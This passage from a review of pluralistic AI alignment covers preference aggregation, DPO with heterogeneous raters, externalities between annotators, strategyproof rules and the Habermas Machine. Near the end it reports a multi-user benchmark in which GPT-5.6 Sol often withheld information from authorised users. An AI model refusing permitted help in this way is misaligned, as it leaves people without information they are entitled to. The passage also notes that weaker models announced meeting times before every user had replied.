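| Marriage | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plurality counts only first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases, so the choice of rule seems to matter more when jurors disagree. Each juror ranks responses only by its own reward. This leaves out any concern for other jurors, so a juror can't give way to someone with more at stake.

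New people can join the jury later, after answering a small set of questions. Freedman proves that if the jury keeps people from the last $\omega$ rounds of recruitment and values move by at most $\delta$ per round, old answers add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the error. With five rounds and $\delta=0.02$, the limit is 0.04. A shorter window lowers this part of the error but leaves fewer jurors, who represent the population less accurately. The components stay fixed, so if people start to care about something that no component captures, new jurors can't express it.

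### Why one shared reward must be a weighted sum

Some developers need one reward for training a single policy, perhaps because they won't know who is using it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that such a reward must be an affine combination of the rewards of the different types of people, which means a weighted sum plus a constant.

Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to a constant, so adding 10 to all of one type's rewards shouldn't change which response is best for everyone. The table shows the effect of this addition under three ways of combining two types' rewards.

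| Response | Rewards | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Y | 8 and 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| X, with 10 added for the second type | 3 and 13 | 16 | 39 | 3 |
| Y, with 10 added for the second type | 8 and 11 | 19 | 88 | 8 |

The sum favours Y by 3 both times. The product, which is Nash welfare, switches from X to Y, and so does the rule that protects the worse-off type. In general, if such constants can't matter, the combined advantage of one response over another can depend only on each type's gap between them. The proof in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* then shows that combined advantages must add up when the gaps do. Under mild conditions such as continuity, only a weighted sum has this property. (An increasing transformation of a weighted sum ranks responses in the same way, so the result really concerns the ranking.)

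This rules out Nash welfare only if comparisons are the sole evidence. If the developer also knew of an outcome that each type considers neutral, the constants would be fixed and the other rules could be used again. The result also doesn't apply to Freedman's jury, because a vote on one response can depend on the other candidates. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The paper favours weighting everyone equally, but accepts that a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

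Group labels can change the outcome with real data. The researchers used a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite. The Borda rule instead chose "not too likely", which was each group's second or third choice.

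### What averaging requires from the data

The paper offers two ways to train a policy for the average reward without fitting a reward model first. One of them corrects direct preference optimization (DPO) and needs pairs of answers from the same person. Let $g$ be a random person's reward gap between X and Y, and $\bar g$ its average. Then

$$P(X\succ Y)\approx\sigma(\bar g)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

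Ordinary DPO omits the last term, which accounts for disagreement. In the earlier population, where 65% prefer X by 2.44 and 35% prefer Y by 5.16, the average gap is −0.22. Without the correction, the formula predicts that X wins 45% of comparisons, but it wins 60%. The variance of the gap is 13.1, and including it raises the prediction to 62%. A learner with the correction can therefore predict that X wins most comparisons even though Y has the higher average reward.

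To estimate the variance, a second model learns how often the same person would make two particular choices. This shows how much choice probabilities vary between people, and the slope of the logistic curve converts that into a variance of reward gaps. The estimate is too low when preferences are strong, because the curve flattens. In this example the estimate would be only 3.1, and the corrected prediction would be 49%. That may be why a stronger correction than the theory suggests worked better in the researchers' simulations.

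The other method requires every type to judge every pair of responses, and learns only from unanimous answers. Suppose two types have gaps of 2 and −3. Both choose X 4% of the time and both choose Y 11% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of these probabilities is $e^{2-3}$, so the learner can recover the sum of the gaps from unanimous answers, and therefore their average, −0.5. The learner discards the other 84% of the data. With ten types, each equally likely to choose either response, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous on average. The researchers prove that with more than three types, no method that scores each comparison separately in this way can use the disagreements and still be sure of finding the best policy.

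A test of this method used chatbot data with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The policy's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The training data came from sampling answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. A developer can use the data more efficiently by fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the comparisons. Each type's reward may include concern for the other types, but none of these methods measures that concern separately.

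### Whose comparisons to collect

Developers can reduce the cost by asking a language model to predict some people's answers from their profiles. The predictions are worse for some people than for others, so developers have to decide whom to ask directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fair allocation problem. It gives each person a utility equal to one minus the average squared error of that person's labels, and counts a real answer as having no error.

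Their method uses other language models to estimate how wrong each predicted label is. It then repeatedly buys the answer that would raise social welfare the most. For a person with current utility $U_i$ and weight $w_i$, the value of an answer is roughly

$$\text{expected reduction in error}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

The developer chooses the weights and can use them to give priority to a particular group. $\rho$ works like the exponent of a power mean, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=-5$, the same improvement counts 2.7 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with 0.8, so it would still count more if the person with 0.8 had twice the weight. Each answer improves only one person's labels, and further answers from that person add less and less, so collecting the best answer at each step maximises the estimated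 welfare exactly.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive accuracy between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. However, these policies learned from synthetic personas, so even the true labels were simulated. The utilities measure how accurately the training data represent each person, but not whether one person cares how well the data represent another.

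### How one person's answers affect everyone else

Adding Ana's answers to the training data can make the model worse for Ben. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this a participation externality. It equals Ben's welfare under a model trained on everyone's answers minus his welfare under a model trained without Ana's. They measure welfare relative to a model that chooses by flipping a coin:

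$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_n(z)\,(p(z)-\tfrac12)\big],$$

where $g_n(z)$ is person $n$'s utility gap between the two options in question $z$ and $p(z)$ is the chance that the model picks the first option. Suppose there is one question, on which Ana prefers the first option by 3 and Ben and Chloe each prefer the second by 1. A model that maximises total utility picks the first option, which gives Ben a welfare of −0.5. Without Ana it would pick the second and give him 0.5, so her externality on him is −1.

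The researchers fitted linear preferences to real choices in four datasets. In one, Community Alignment, they used 2,387 annotators' judgements of language-model responses. The model that maximised average welfare left some of these annotators worse off than coin flips would, as did ordinary pooled training. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for everyone, which has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people at the minimum. Doing so lowers average welfare, and a small number of people account for most of the loss to everyone else.

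The estimates for particular pairs of people are less reliable. Externalities calculated separately from two random halves of each person's answers correlated at 0.90 in a dataset on kidney allocation, but only at 0.39 in Community Alignment and 0.08 in Moral Machine, a dataset of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### Strategic answers and what it costs to prevent them

Annotators who know their answers shape the model may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose Ana slightly prefers X and would honestly choose it 60% of the time. If she always chooses X, its pooled win rate rises, and the trained model picks it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a person can always gain by exaggerating, and can gain more by exaggerating further. This incentive disappears if everyone's honest answer is always the option they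 prefer.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can benefit from a false report. One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a random person for each question and follows that person's preference. Ana's report matters only when the rule picks her, and then an honest report gets her the option she prefers. A single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this rule, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. The table shows how much average welfare the rule loses compared with the best possible model, when everyone has equal weight and reports honestly. The margin is the average difference between the shares of people who favour the more popular and less popular options.

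| Dataset | Welfare loss | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The 26.0% figure for Community Alignment is therefore the share of the best model's gain over coin flips that random dictatorship loses, not a participation externality or the damage done by dishonest annotators. If the average utility gap were equally large on every question and always favoured the majority's choice, a margin of 0.60 would mean a loss of 40%. The actual loss is smaller because majorities were larger on questions with larger utility gaps.

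The loss from random dictatorship has no general limit. If nine people prefer Y by 1 and one person prefers X by 10, X has the higher average utility, but random dictatorship picks Y 90% of the time and does worse than a coin flip. The 26.0% loss is specific to this rule. Majority voting on each question is also strategyproof in this model, and would probably have lost less in these datasets.

The proofs require utilities that add up across questions, so they don't cover inseparable preferences, such as Dan's wish to give Ana and Ben one ticket each. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study manipulation when the learner has a limited number of noisy answers and propose an approximately strategyproof method based on medians.

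The framework represents concern for others with a parameter called public spirit. At a value of 0.5, a person accepts any loss no larger than the gain in average welfare. The designer chooses this value, and the researchers didn't measure it. In the kidney data, participants' preferences are about patients, so a participant's "welfare" means how closely the model follows that participant's views. This measure doesn't include concern for participants with different views.

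### One statement for a known group

An assistant can affect people whose preferences it hasn't learned. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve other people, some of whom never used it. For example, if Ana's assistant makes plans that include Chloe, it may have no comparisons from Chloe.

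The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, avoids this problem by asking every member of a small group for a written opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their comments to revise it. An earlier system by Bakker and colleagues, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* mentions, also learned to predict individual preferences in order to write consensus statements.

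The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population, but this was part of the original project, so it isn't an independent replication.

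Members of these groups rank complete statements, so Ana can favour a draft because it treats Ben's objection fairly. Her concern for Ben can influence the result, but her ranking doesn't show how much of her preference comes from that concern.

This matters if a developer wants to add up the members' rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben would each enjoy the quiz 1.2 more than the cinema, and Chloe would enjoy the cinema 2 more than the quiz. The sum of their own enjoyment favours the quiz by 0.4. If Ana and Ben also give half weight to Chloe's enjoyment when they compare plans, each prefers the quiz by only 0.2, and the sum of the stated preferences favours the cinema by 1.6. Chloe's enjoyment counts twice as much in this sum as in the first. Some people would call that double counting, and others would say it respects what Ana and Ben want. To let the group choose between these views, the assistant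 would have to learn how much each member would enjoy each plan separately from what they prefer for the group.

### Assistants with several users

Yang and colleagues used the Muses-Bench benchmark to test whether assistants follow a given rule about whose wishes take priority. The benchmark has three office tasks. In the first, users with different levels of authority give conflicting instructions, and the model must decide which to follow. In the second, it must protect confidential information while answering people who have permission to see it. In the third, it must find a meeting time by asking everyone when they are available. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

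| Model | Choosing instructions | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed restricted information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to that information. The models were also worse at carrying out the instructions they should have followed when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped over long conversations, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

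Scheduling was harder when users didn't state all their constraints at once. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of cases with full information and 75.0% with partial information, and weaker models sometimes announced a time before every user had responded. A language model played the users, and the researchers weighted them equally. A proposed time counts as a success if it fits every required person's stated availability, so the score doesn't measure whether anyone would accept a less convenient time to help a colleague.
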